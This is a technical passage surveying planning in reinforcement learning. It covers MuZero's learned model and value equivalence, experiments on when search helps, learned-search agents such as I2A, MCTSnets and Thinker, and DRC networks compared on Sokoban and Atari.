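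MuZero trains the network's policy to match the search policy, using a cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's scores (before the softmax that turns them into probabilities) is the predicted probability minus the target. That is 0.325 for A and −0.325 for B, so gradient descent lowers A's score and raises B's. The next search from this position will start with priors closer to this search's policy.

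The prior can also prevent the search from discovering a better action. If the priors were 0.95 and 0.05 and A's average stayed at 0.2, B would get its first visit only in the 40th simulation. A search of eight simulations would give A a target of 1 and reinforce the mistake. During self-play, MuZero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that the search sometimes tries unlikely actions.

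### Training on unrolled steps

MuZero plays games with its search and stores the observations, actions, rewards, search policies and search values. A training step picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and runs the dynamics function forward $K=5$ times along the actions that the program really took. The loss compares the predictions at each step with what the game recorded:

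$$L_t(\theta)=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[D_v(v_t^k,z_{t+k})+D_r(r_t^k,u_{t+k})+D_p(\mathbf{p}_t^k,\pi_{t+k})\right]$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and each $D$ measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The targets are the observed reward $u$, the search policy $\pi$ and the value target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final outcome. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate from ten steps later.

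At $k=3$, for example, MuZero computes the abstract state from the observations at time $t$ with three runs of the dynamics function. The loss trains the policy predicted from that state to match the policy from the full search that MuZero ran from the real position at time $t+3$. The model therefore learns to predict the result of a later search. Gradients pass through the five-step chain but not through the search tree, much as in the value prediction network, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. MuZero's main addition is the learned policy, which provides priors for the search and can also choose moves without it.

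Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without using the rules inside its search tree. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best agent, which was model-free. Most of the computation went into generating games with search. For each board game, the team used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for this and 16 to train the network.

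### What value equivalence requires

MuZero's loss has no term for the next observation, so its model, like the Predictron's, only has to be value equivalent. Schrittwieser and colleagues use this term to mean that a sequence of actions from a given real state should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment.

Grimm and colleagues later gave the idea a formal definition, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, summarise. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state. The $k$-step Bellman update $\mathcal{T}^k_{\pi}v$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ for $k$ steps, plus the discounted $v$ of the state reached. If $\mathcal{T}^k_{m,\pi}v$ is the same quantity computed in a model $m$, the order-$k$ value-equivalent models for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$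 are

$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\left\{m:\ \mathcal{T}^k_{m,\pi}v=\mathcal{T}^k_{\pi}v\ \text{ for all }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}\right\}$$

As $k$ goes to infinity, discounting removes the influence of $v$, and the condition becomes that the model gives the true value of every policy in $\Pi$. If a model meets this condition for all deterministic policies, planning with it is guaranteed to be optimal. Grimm and colleagues also proved that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in this condition.

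A model can be value equivalent for one choice of $\Pi$ but not for another. Suppose that going right earns 1, going left earns 0, and either move ends the episode. If the program always went right during training, a model that predicts a reward of 1 for both moves fits every recorded example. It is value equivalent for the policy "always right" but wrong by 1 for "always left". A search over this model gives both moves the same value, so only the prior keeps the program going right. The program acts perfectly, but if left became the better move, it would have no way to find out.

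### Policies the model has not followed

He and colleagues tested how much this problem affects trained agents. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given policy, they compared the total reward the model predicted over a few steps with the total in the real environment. They looked no further ahead than the model was unrolled in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

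He and colleagues found that the model's errors on MuZero's own policy were near zero over short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon. The errors also grew as the test policy moved away from the policies that had produced the training data. They conclude that the model is generally not accurate enough to evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does.

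Yet in all three environments, MuZero with search did substantially better than its raw policy throughout training. He and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the prior, which steers the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. They note that the value estimates at the ends of the branches may also contribute, along with the model. They tentatively suggest that the model may work much like the tree in TreeQN, as a more powerful way to represent a policy and value. Even so, the search is useful, though it can't improve the raw policy very far.

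### Looking at abstract states through a decoder

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) made the abstract states visible by training MuZero with a decoder that turns them back into observations. The experiments used the board games 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In Atari, the decoder reproduced small moving objects poorly from early on. It lost the ball in Breakout even without unrolling, and it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. When Guei and colleagues unrolled the model from the start of a game to its end, the decoded board positions still followed the real sequence, while the Atari ones drifted from it. Errors were also larger on positions from early in training, which the latest network no longer encountered.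 This agrees with He and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar policies.

The training method limits what these pictures show about ordinary MuZero. The decoder's error also applies to unrolled states, which ties them to real observations in a way the original loss does not. The Atari agents also trained with state grounding, which is meant to limit the drift that *Visualizing MuZero Models* found between predicted and encoded states. Adding the decoder changed playing strength little overall, but the agents were small. They scored about 4,500 on Ms. Pacman, against 243,000 for the original MuZero, although the two teams measured the score differently.

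Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree and found that the search had placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had done so, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. MuZero's training encourages this accuracy by treating a finished game as a state that repeats forever, so the model can get the value right without explicitly representing the end of the game.

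Guei and colleagues also studied how errors that grow with depth affect the search. MCTS ranks actions by averages over many nodes, so they compared averages of 1, 15 and 30 of the network's successive value predictions with the averages it gave when it encoded the real positions. In Go, averaging reduced the error considerably, because the predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the error stayed within a narrow range. They also argue theoretically that errors averaging zero don't prevent the search from eventually settling on the best action.

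This explains part of MuZero's tolerance for a poor model, but the measurements followed the moves that the agent played. A search also has to judge the moves it rejects, and He and colleagues found the model least reliable for those. Errors on rejected moves need not average to zero, and the selection rule returns most often to actions whose estimated values are too high. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations at play time, Go and Gomoku agents kept improving, while Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the number reached the thousands.

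### Search width and replanning

A planner's success depends on its model, how many candidates it examines, and how often it replans. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) separated these factors in JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two planners that, unlike MuZero, have no learned value or policy prior. Both encode an image of the goal, predict the abstract state that a sequence of actions would lead to, and score the sequence by that state's distance from the encoded goal. The search repeatedly samples sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, and samples the next round near them. The agent then carries out the average of the best sequences from the last round.

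Zhang and Li ran the candidate sequences in the simulator to see which ones succeeded. The table gives success rates for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task. The narrow search used 5 rounds of 64 samples, and the wide search used 30 rounds of 300. "Some candidate" is the share of episodes in which at least one sequence in the final round succeeded.

| Task and search | One plan | Replanning | Some candidate | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate |
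|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, narrow | 61.8% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, wide | 77.1% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T, narrow | 12.5% | 36.1% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T, wide | 67.4% | 68.1% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall, narrow | 27.1% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall, wide | 73.6% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

PointMaze and Wall are navigation tasks, and in Push-T the agent pushes a block to a target. After a narrow search, the top-scored sequence was much better than a random one, but it often failed when another candidate would have succeeded. After a wide search, choosing among the final candidates by score was no better than choosing at random. The score was still useful, because it had already selected the region that all the final candidates came from.

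Replanning made up for many errors in PointMaze and Wall, even after a wide search. In Push-T, it helped after a narrow search but hardly at all after a wide one. When Zhang and Li replaced the predicted outcome with the real one and kept the same measure of distance to the goal, the ranking of PointMaze candidates became almost perfect, while the Push-T ranking barely improved. The PointMaze errors therefore came from the model's predictions, while the Push-T errors came from the distance measure, which was a poor guide even with perfect predictions.

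These results don't transfer directly to MuZero, which uses a value function instead of a goal distance and searches again at every move. But they show that a planner can succeed in 91% of episodes with a model that ranks its final candidates poorly, so a high score for MuZero is weak evidence that its model is accurate.

### Removing search from one place at a time

MuZero uses its search to choose moves while collecting experience, to create the policy targets, and to choose moves at test time. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* measured each use separately, on eight tasks:

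- Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid, three simulated bodies that the agent controls through their joints
- Hero and Ms. Pacman, two Atari games
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in each episode
- Sokoban
- 9×9 Go, against Pachi, a program with the strength of a strong amateur

The researchers trained ten agents per task for most versions of MuZero. The minimal version used only one step of lookahead to create targets and acted from the raw policy. Other versions added deep search to the targets, to acting during training, or to both. All these versions used the raw policy at test time. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 is that of the full MuZero, which also searches at test time. The tasks are ordered by how much the score fell when only the search at test time was removed, largest fall first.

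| Task | Search in both | Search in targets only | Search in training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

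The minimal version had a median score of 46.7. Search during training raised it to 90.3, and search at test time accounted for the rest of the improvement. Whether search mattered more for choosing training moves or for computing learning targets depended on the task. In Sokoban, an agent that used search for its training moves but not its targets solved nothing, while Acrobot showed the opposite pattern. An agent can play better moves in training without learning from them if its targets are based on only one step of lookahead, and good targets don't help an agent that never reaches a reward.

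The researchers varied the depth of the tree during training, which made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban and Go, although a limit of two steps still gave reasonable performance, and they hurt performance in Minipacman. The researchers also tried applying the selection formula only at the root and sampling moves from the prior after that. This simpler search doesn't need a tree, and it did as well as the full tree search in every task except Go. The number of simulations mattered more than depth. Increasing it had a strong overall benefit in every task, but too many simulations lowered the results in several.

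Finally, they gave trained agents more simulations at test time in every environment except Go. The full MuZero scored a median of 7.4 points above agents with no search, but raising the budget to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator added only about two points. One exception was Ms. Pacman, where the simulator more than doubled the score but also gave the search information hidden from the agent, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

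Performance collapsed with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations of this search try each action once and choose the one with the highest resulting value. This did much worse than the raw policy. The simulator's transitions were exact, so the errors came from the value function, which had seen few of the positions that follow bad moves. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in the value function as well as in the model.

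The same weakness limited how well agents transferred to new situations. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to about 125 simulations, and beyond that it hurt performance. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

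### Better targets or better moves

This evidence may mean that MuZero's search matters mainly for training the network. Agents that searched only in training kept about 90% of the full agent's score, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Atari their trained network played well with a single simulation, which is equivalent to using the raw policy. Searching during play improved results slightly, up to about 100 simulations.

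Two of their other experiments support this reading. In Ms. Pacman, they replaced the training objective with model-free Q-learning, keeping the network size and amount of training the same, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They also tested a version of MuZero that reruns its search on old games with the latest network, which produces new training targets without new experience. After 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731% of the human level, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent in the comparison. The search can improve training a great deal without looking far ahead. In Ms. Pacman, an agent trained with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, still learned an effective policy.

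The Go results suggest instead that search remains necessary when the agent chooses a move. The 9×9 agent won 72% of its games against Pachi with search and 40% without it. On the full board, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about a tenth of a second per move, then gave it up to ten seconds, and it kept gaining strength at the same rate as AlphaZero with the true rules. Longer searches also kept helping throughout training, so the raw policy did not gradually absorb their benefit. However, He and colleagues note that Danihelka and colleagues later reached strong play in Go with as few as two or four simulations per move by improving the search procedure. Go may therefore need only a small search at decision time.

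The disagreement depends largely on whether a network can store what the search finds. An Atari agent repeatedly meets similar situations, so a policy trained on search results can cover most of them. A game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, where the best move may depend on an exact sequence of replies. Acrobot doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a small control task, yet removing search at test time reduced the agent's score from 620 to 203.

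How large the benefit of search looks also depends on the measure. In Sokoban, the raw policy kept 88% of the full agent's normalised score, but it solved 85% of levels, compared with 97% for the full agent, so it failed about five times as often. Judging by normalised score alone therefore seems to understate the value of search at decision time in a puzzle where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

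## Agents that are given a model and learn how to use it

MuZero learns its model but searches with rules its designers fixed. In another group of agents, the designers provide the model, either the real simulator or a trained network, and the agent learns some or all of the search rules. Experiments with these agents test whether a network can learn to use a model through gradient descent.

### Imagination-Augmented Agents

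Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left only the interpretation of the simulations to be learned. Their agent, I2A, chooses each move in four stages:

1. It simulates one possible future, called a rollout, for each available action. The rollout starts with that action, and a small network called the rollout policy picks the rest. After each action, the environment model predicts the next image and reward.
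2. An LSTM, the rollout encoder, reads each rollout from its last step back to its first and turns it into a vector of 512 numbers.
3. A separate convolutional network, the model-free path, reads only the real image.
4. The final layers combine the rollout vectors with the output of the model-free path to produce action probabilities and a value estimate.

I2A's rollouts never branch after the first action. The value prediction network and MuZero add up predicted rewards by a formula, but I2A's encoder learns what to extract from a rollout. It can detect that a rollout solved a subproblem without earning a reward, or ignore a rollout that looks wrong. The encoder reads each rollout backwards, similar to the way value iteration passes values back, though Weber and colleagues found that the order made little difference.

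The rollout policy learns by distillation, with an extra loss that trains it to match the full agent's choices so that the simulated futures resemble what the agent would do. The rest of I2A, except the environment model, learns by a model-free actor-critic method. Weber and colleagues trained the environment model beforehand on games played by a partly trained model-free agent, because random play earns too few rewards to learn from, and then froze its weights. Pretraining took fewer than 100 million frames. Even counting those frames, I2A was ahead of the baselines after about 300 million.

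On Sokoban, I2A with five-step rollouts solved 85% of levels after a billion training steps. A standard network with three convolutional layers solved less than 60%. Doubling the units in each layer gave that network slightly more weights than I2A and raised its score to 70%. All agents trained on levels with four boxes, and I2A also did better on levels with other numbers of boxes.

| Boxes in the test level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
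|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2A | 99.5% | 97% | 92% | 87% | 77% | 66% | 53% |
| Standard network | 97% | 87% | 72% | 60% | 47% | 32% | 23% |

I2A also does much more computation than either baseline, which might have explained its lead. To test this, Weber and colleagues replaced the environment model with a function that returns the current image unchanged. This "copy-model" agent has as many trainable weights as I2A and does as much computation, but it did far worse on Sokoban, so the predictions were helping I2A. The control doesn't show that I2A is better than every network without a model, and in a later re-run I2A did much worse than a generic recurrent network.

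On MiniPacman, the benefit of predictions depended on the task. When eating food earned points, as in the ordinary game, the copy-model agent scored 919, I2A 859 and the standard network 192, so I2A's architecture helped even without predictions. When only power pills and catching ghosts earned points, I2A scored 334 and the copy-model agent 33. The same environment model worked for all five MiniPacman tasks because only the rewards differed.

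### Short rollouts and bad predictions

Longer rollouts improved I2A on Sokoban, with diminishing returns. The agent did much better with three steps than with one, and better still with five. With 15 steps it solved more than 90% of levels, but Weber and colleagues used five for most experiments because 15 was much slower. The best agents needed about 50 moves to finish a level, so five steps cover only about a tenth of a solution, but that is enough to show that a push will leave a box stuck against a wall.

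The environment model didn't need to predict rewards either. An agent that received only predicted images learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels.

The most informative experiment used a deliberately poor environment model. The model had fewer weights, and its errors built up over a rollout until boxes disappeared or appeared twice. I2A did slightly better with this model than with the accurate one, which Weber and colleagues attribute mainly to chance.

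A comparison agent without the encoder summed each rollout's predicted rewards, added a value estimate for the last state, and favoured the action with the highest total. This agent did about as well as the standard network when given the accurate model, but its performance collapsed with the poor one.

The comparison removed both the encoder and the model-free path, so I2A might have coped with the poor model only by ignoring its rollouts. This is unlikely, because the copy-model agent kept the model-free path and did badly. I2A must have gotten useful information from the poor model, probably from the first steps of each rollout, before errors accumulated.

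Weber and colleagues also counted the calls each method made to a nearly perfect model. I2A solved 87% of levels with about 1,400 calls per level, while MCTS needed about 25,000 to solve the same share. Their MCTS used a trained value network but no learned policy to steer it toward likely moves, so the gap probably overstates I2A's advantage over a search like MuZero's.

### MCTSnets

I2A's rollouts follow a fixed pattern. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) kept the overall structure of tree search and replaced each rule inside it with a trained network.

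| Part of the search | MCTS with a value network | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| Record kept at each node | Visit counts and average results | A vector of 128 numbers |
| Evaluating a new node | The value network's estimate | An embedding network writes the node's first vector |
| Choosing a branch | A formula using the counts and averages | A policy network reads the vectors |
| Updating a parent node | A running average | A backup network combines the parent's and child's vectors |
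| Choosing the move | The most-visited action | A readout network reads the root's vector |

The designers still fix the order of the steps in each simulation. The backup network updates the parent's vector $h_s$ by

$$h_s \leftarrow h_s + g(\phi)\,f(\phi),\qquad \phi=(h_s,\,h_{s'},\,r,\,a)$$

where $h_{s'}$ is the child's vector, $r$ the reward, $a$ the action, $f$ a proposed change, and $g$ a gate between 0 and 1. Ordinary MCTS has an update of the same form. After $N$ visits, it moves the average $Q$ toward the new result $R$ by $\frac{1}{N+1}(R-Q)$, so the gate is $\frac{1}{N+1}$ and the proposed change is $R-Q$. MCTS sets its gate by counting visits, while MCTSnet can open or close its gate depending on what the search has found.

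Gradients can pass through the vectors but not through the discrete choice of branch. Guez and colleagues trained those choices with a reinforcement learning update that rewards a branch if the network ends up more confident in the correct move. With dozens of choices behind each move, it is hard to tell which ones helped. They therefore credited each simulation with the drop in error from that simulation onward, using a discount to give later changes less weight. Suppose the errors after four simulations are 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5. The error fell by 0.3 in the second simulation and by 0.7 in total by the end of the search, so full credit for the second simulation would be 0.7. With a discount of 0.5, the credit is 0.3 − 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.375. Discounted credit trained the network better than full credit, although full credit matches the true objective.

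Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet to imitate the moves of an ordinary MCTS, which ran about 2,000 simulations per move on 250,000 Sokoban levels and solved about 92% of them. MCTSnet used the real simulator and ran 25 simulations per move.

| Method, 25 simulations per move | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| MCTS with a value network | about 30% |
| MCTS with value and policy networks | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 84% |

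MCTS with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. In another test, MCTSnet was given a sham simulator that always returned the current position and no reward. This version had the same weights and did as much computation but solved fewer levels, so MCTSnet was using the simulated positions.

Guez and colleagues also varied the parts separately:

- A plain network in place of the gated backup did worse with 10 simulations and became numerically unstable with more than 25.
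- An MCTSnet that chose branches at random still did reasonably well, because it kept its learned vectors and backups. Learning to choose branches improved it further.
- A policy prior, learned without a model, chose branches well but not as well as the best learned rule.
- Networks trained with more simulations generally reached better results with less training.

The results for random branches suggest that MCTSnet gained a lot from storing and combining richer information, not only from choosing better branches to search. Imitation also makes its learning problem easier than I2A's, because the training examples give the move that a search 80 times longer would choose. MCTSnet therefore shows that a network can compress a long search into a short one, but not that it would have learned to search from rewards alone.

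### Thinker

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) treats the model as part of the environment and lets the agent decide which futures to simulate. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps, each running the learned model one step forward. At each one, it also chooses whether to continue from the simulated state or reset to the present. The program forces a reset after five steps in a row, so the 19 steps allow three full rollouts and a shorter one, or more rollouts if the agent resets early.

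The Imagination-based Planner, introduced by Pascanu, Li and colleagues in *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017), was a forerunner of this idea. Its "manager" network chose between acting and imagining, and could imagine from the real state or an earlier simulated one. In a task of steering a spaceship past planets, the paper penalized the agent for each imagined step. As the penalty rose, the agent imagined less and eventually stopped, and its steering got worse. The planner learned partly by passing gradients through its model, which suits continuous actions such as thruster forces. Thinker uses the model only as a black box and learns by an ordinary actor-critic method, with the same update for real actions, imaginary actions and resets.

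The agent can learn to choose imaginary steps well even though they earn no reward in the basic design. Chung and colleagues suggest that this is possible because of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Suppose the critic's estimate is 4 points, and an imaginary step then finds a plan worth 6 according to the model. If the critic raises its estimate to 6, the rise of 2 acts like a reward for the step that found the plan. In their main experiments, Chung and colleagues also rewarded the agent directly for finding better plans and gradually reduced this bonus to zero during training. Removing the bonus made little difference.

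The agent gets considerable help interpreting its simulations. For the current real state and the latest simulated one, it receives the model's value estimate and the output of the "base policy", a network trained to copy the agent's real moves. It also receives "hints" for each action: the average and best returns of the rollouts through that action, and its number of visits. MCTS relies on similar statistics, but the agent does not have to use them.

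### Results on Sokoban and Atari

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 95% of levels. The same learning method without a model solved 57%, and the generic recurrent network from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* solved 93%. At 20 million frames, Thinker solved 88% and the recurrent network 80%. These frame counts exclude Thinker's imaginary steps. On the same hardware, Thinker took about seven days to train, compared with two for the recurrent network and one for the agent without a model.

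On 57 Atari games, Thinker's median score after 200 million frames was 261% of the human level, compared with 102% for the same method without a model. Thinker's base policy, acting without any imaginary steps, reached 160%. Stronger model-free agents existed, and one of them, LASER, had a median of 431%. The gains varied enormously between games:

| Game | Same method, no model | Thinker's base policy | Thinker |
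|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 1,046 | 43,691 | 843,973 |
| Seaquest | 1,501 | 32,993 | 432,855 |
| Breakout | 594 | 661 | 840 |
| Ms. Pacman | 7,118 | 2,685 | 4,206 |
| Alien | 13,869 | 229 | 230 |

Each score in the table comes from a single training run. Chung and colleagues think Thinker does best in games with fast-moving objects, whose paths a model can predict. They think it does worst in games like Ms. Pacman, where each action changes so little that five steps cover too little play. They tuned its settings only on Sokoban, which may explain some of the failures.

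### What the agent did with its imaginary steps

In one published Sokoban example, the agent simulated four rollouts that pushed different boxes toward the targets. It then followed the third, which had a high predicted return, for its next five real moves.

Across 20,000 positions, the trained agent's choices differed from those of MCTS. MCTS resets after every new node, but the agent tended to keep extending a promising rollout and to reset when it went badly, for example after simulating a push that left a box stuck. When Chung and colleagues raised the depth limit from five to ten, the agent searched much deeper, but its final score hardly changed. The agent's real moves depended on returns as well as visit counts, and the best return of an action predicted the agent's choice better than the action's visit count or average return.

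Chung and colleagues then ran MCTS on the agent's own model. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to solve as many levels as the agent did with its 20 steps. Some of this difference may come from the model, which had trained on the agent's own moves and may be less reliable on other moves that MCTS tries. The agent also receives the model's internal state and stores its recent steps, so it can continue a plan from one move to the next.

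Other experiments on Sokoban show which parts the agent needed:

- Replacing the imaginary actions with random ones made the results much worse, so the agent had learned where to look.
- The agent could manage without the hints or without its memory, but not without both. With neither, it had no record of earlier rollouts and failed to learn to plan.
- Without the base policy and value estimates, it failed to learn at all.
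- The model had to predict future images. A version much like MuZero's model, which doesn't predict them, did worse.

Later work suggests that the agent follows these plans. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. For MuZero, giving this network the most-visited rollout from the search raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's rollouts gave a similar gain, although Thinker does not have to carry out what it has simulated.

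### When a simulator helps

A fixed search treats a prediction the same way whether the model is reliable or not. A prior like MuZero's can limit the damage by steering the search toward familiar moves, but the search can't learn, for example, that its model fails after the third step. I2A can learn this because its encoder is trained on the rewards the agent actually receives. Thinker also trains its imaginary actions on real outcomes, so a plan that works only because of a mistake in the model brings no reward when the agent tries it. However, Chung and colleagues didn't test Thinker with a deliberately damaged model, as Weber and colleagues did with I2A, so the direct evidence for coping with model errors comes mainly from I2A.

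Training also seems to need something useful to start from. Thinker fails without a base policy and value estimates, which fits the theoretical analysis in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025). That paper treats thinking as a way for an agent to change its own internal state before acting, and concludes that model-free training produces thinking steps only if the initial policy already contains useful behaviour for them to trigger. Similarly, an imaginary step in Thinker helps only if the agent gets a reasonable estimate of the resulting state's value. The cases differ because Thinker's base policy starts untrained and improves along with the agent.

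Giving agents a simulator without training them to use it helps much less. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. In four interactive tasks, including Sokoban, the models could try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. All but the GPT-5 models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some almost never used it, and others misread its results. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

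*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) provides the missing training by fine-tuning a multimodal model on examples that alternate proposed actions with predicted images of their results. The examples also show how to return to earlier plans and compare several possible futures before acting. The tasks include Sokoban and mazes. Like MCTSnet, this model learns how to use simulation from demonstrations, whereas Thinker found its own method by trial and error.

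## Built-in planners and generic recurrent networks on the same tasks

Thinker learns how to plan, but its designers still give it a model to plan with and summaries of its simulation results. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues provided neither. They trained a network built from standard parts with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning and compared it with a VIN, ATreeC and I2A on the same puzzles.

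### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The main part of the network is a convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM. It keeps its memory as a grid, rather than as a flat list of numbers like an ordinary LSTM, and updates each cell from the 3×3 patch around it. In Sokoban, two convolutional layers turn the 80×80-pixel image into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers per cell, so each cell lines up with one square of the board. Every module's memory has the same shape as this grid.

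The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(D,N), stacks D of these modules and runs the whole stack for N ticks before each action. Each module has its own weights and reuses them on every tick. On tick $n$, module $d$ collects its inputs into a grid $z$ and computes (leaving out constant terms)

$$f=\sigma(W_f * z),\qquad u=\sigma(W_u * z),\qquad o=\sigma(W_o * z)$$

$$c_d^{n}=f\odot c_d^{n-1}+u\odot\tanh(W_c * z),\qquad h_d^{n}=o\odot\tanh(c_d^{n})$$

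Here $*$ is a convolution, $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The memory is $c$ and the module's output is $h$. The gate $f$ sets how much old memory stays, $u$ how much new content enters, and $o$ how much the module outputs. Suppose a memory entry is 0.6, its new content is 0.8, and the gates are $f=0.9$, $u=0.5$ and $o=0.5$. The memory becomes 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94, and the module outputs 0.5 × tanh(0.94), or about 0.37. If $f$ stayed at 1 and $u$ at 0, the entry would not change from tick to tick.

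After the last tick, the network combines the top module's output with the encoded image, and a layer of 256 units turns the result into action probabilities and a value estimate. Guez and colleagues added four things to the plain stack:

- Every module receives the encoded image on every tick, not just the bottom one.
- The top module's output feeds into the bottom module on the next tick.
- A step called pool-and-inject takes the maximum and the average of each output channel over the whole board, transforms them, and gives the result to every cell on the next tick. Information can then cross the board at once instead of one square at a time.
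- An extra channel marks the edge of the grid.

DRC has no components dedicated to rewards, transitions or a maximum over actions, but it can do many successive computations. DRC(3,3) runs nine module computations before each move, and with 3×3 filters these can carry information nine squares, even without pool-and-inject.

### Three tests of planning

Because Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour, they needed behaviours to look for. They chose three:

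1. **Generalisation.** A planner should cope with new layouts in a space too large to memorise, because it can work out the value of the position in front of it.
2. **Data efficiency.** A planner should need relatively little experience, by the same argument that favours learning a model.
3. **Use of extra thinking time.** A planner should do better when it can compute for longer, especially where a wrong move is irreversible.

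A network with good rules of thumb could do well on the generalisation and data tests without comparing possible futures, if the rules suit the puzzle. The thinking-time test is harder to satisfy that way, because repeating a rule that works in a single pass doesn't improve the result. But real planners can fail this test too, as MuZero's search did in some Atari games, where it got worse when researchers gave it thousands of simulations.

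### Gridworld

The VIN was designed for problems like the 32×32 gridworld. The table gives the share of new maps that each network solved after 1 million and 10 million steps of experience.

| Network | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| CNN, eight layers | 3% | 90% |

The VIN's structure helped it early in training. It had about 20,000 weights to fit, compared with more than 4 million in the DRC, and its assumptions about local moves were correct here. With ten times the experience, the DRC slightly outperformed the VIN, much as the GPPN of Lee and colleagues overtook the VIN on small mazes.

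The final difference of two points is small, and Guez and colleagues produced the two scores differently. For the VIN, they tried 64 combinations of settings and averaged the five best runs. For the DRC, they averaged five runs with settings chosen on Sokoban. The scattered square obstacles also leave most routes fairly direct, so the result does not show how a DRC would handle the winding paths of more than 100 steps on which the GPPN failed.

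### Sokoban

All the networks below trained on the same 900,000 levels. The scores are for separate test levels.

| Network | Kind | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Generic, recurrent, memory shaped like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Generic, feedforward | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Generic, feedforward | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, 15-step rollouts | Learned model with a fixed pattern of rollouts | 21% | 84% |
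| LSTM(3,3) | Generic, recurrent, flat memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built-in tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Built-in value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The DRC left 1% of levels unsolved, a quarter as many as the next-best network. More surprisingly, two feedforward networks with no model or memory finished ahead of all three agents with built-in planning (I2A, the VIN and ATreeC). These were the plain CNN and the ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers. The CNN was ahead of all three agents even at 20 million steps, where a good inductive bias should help most.

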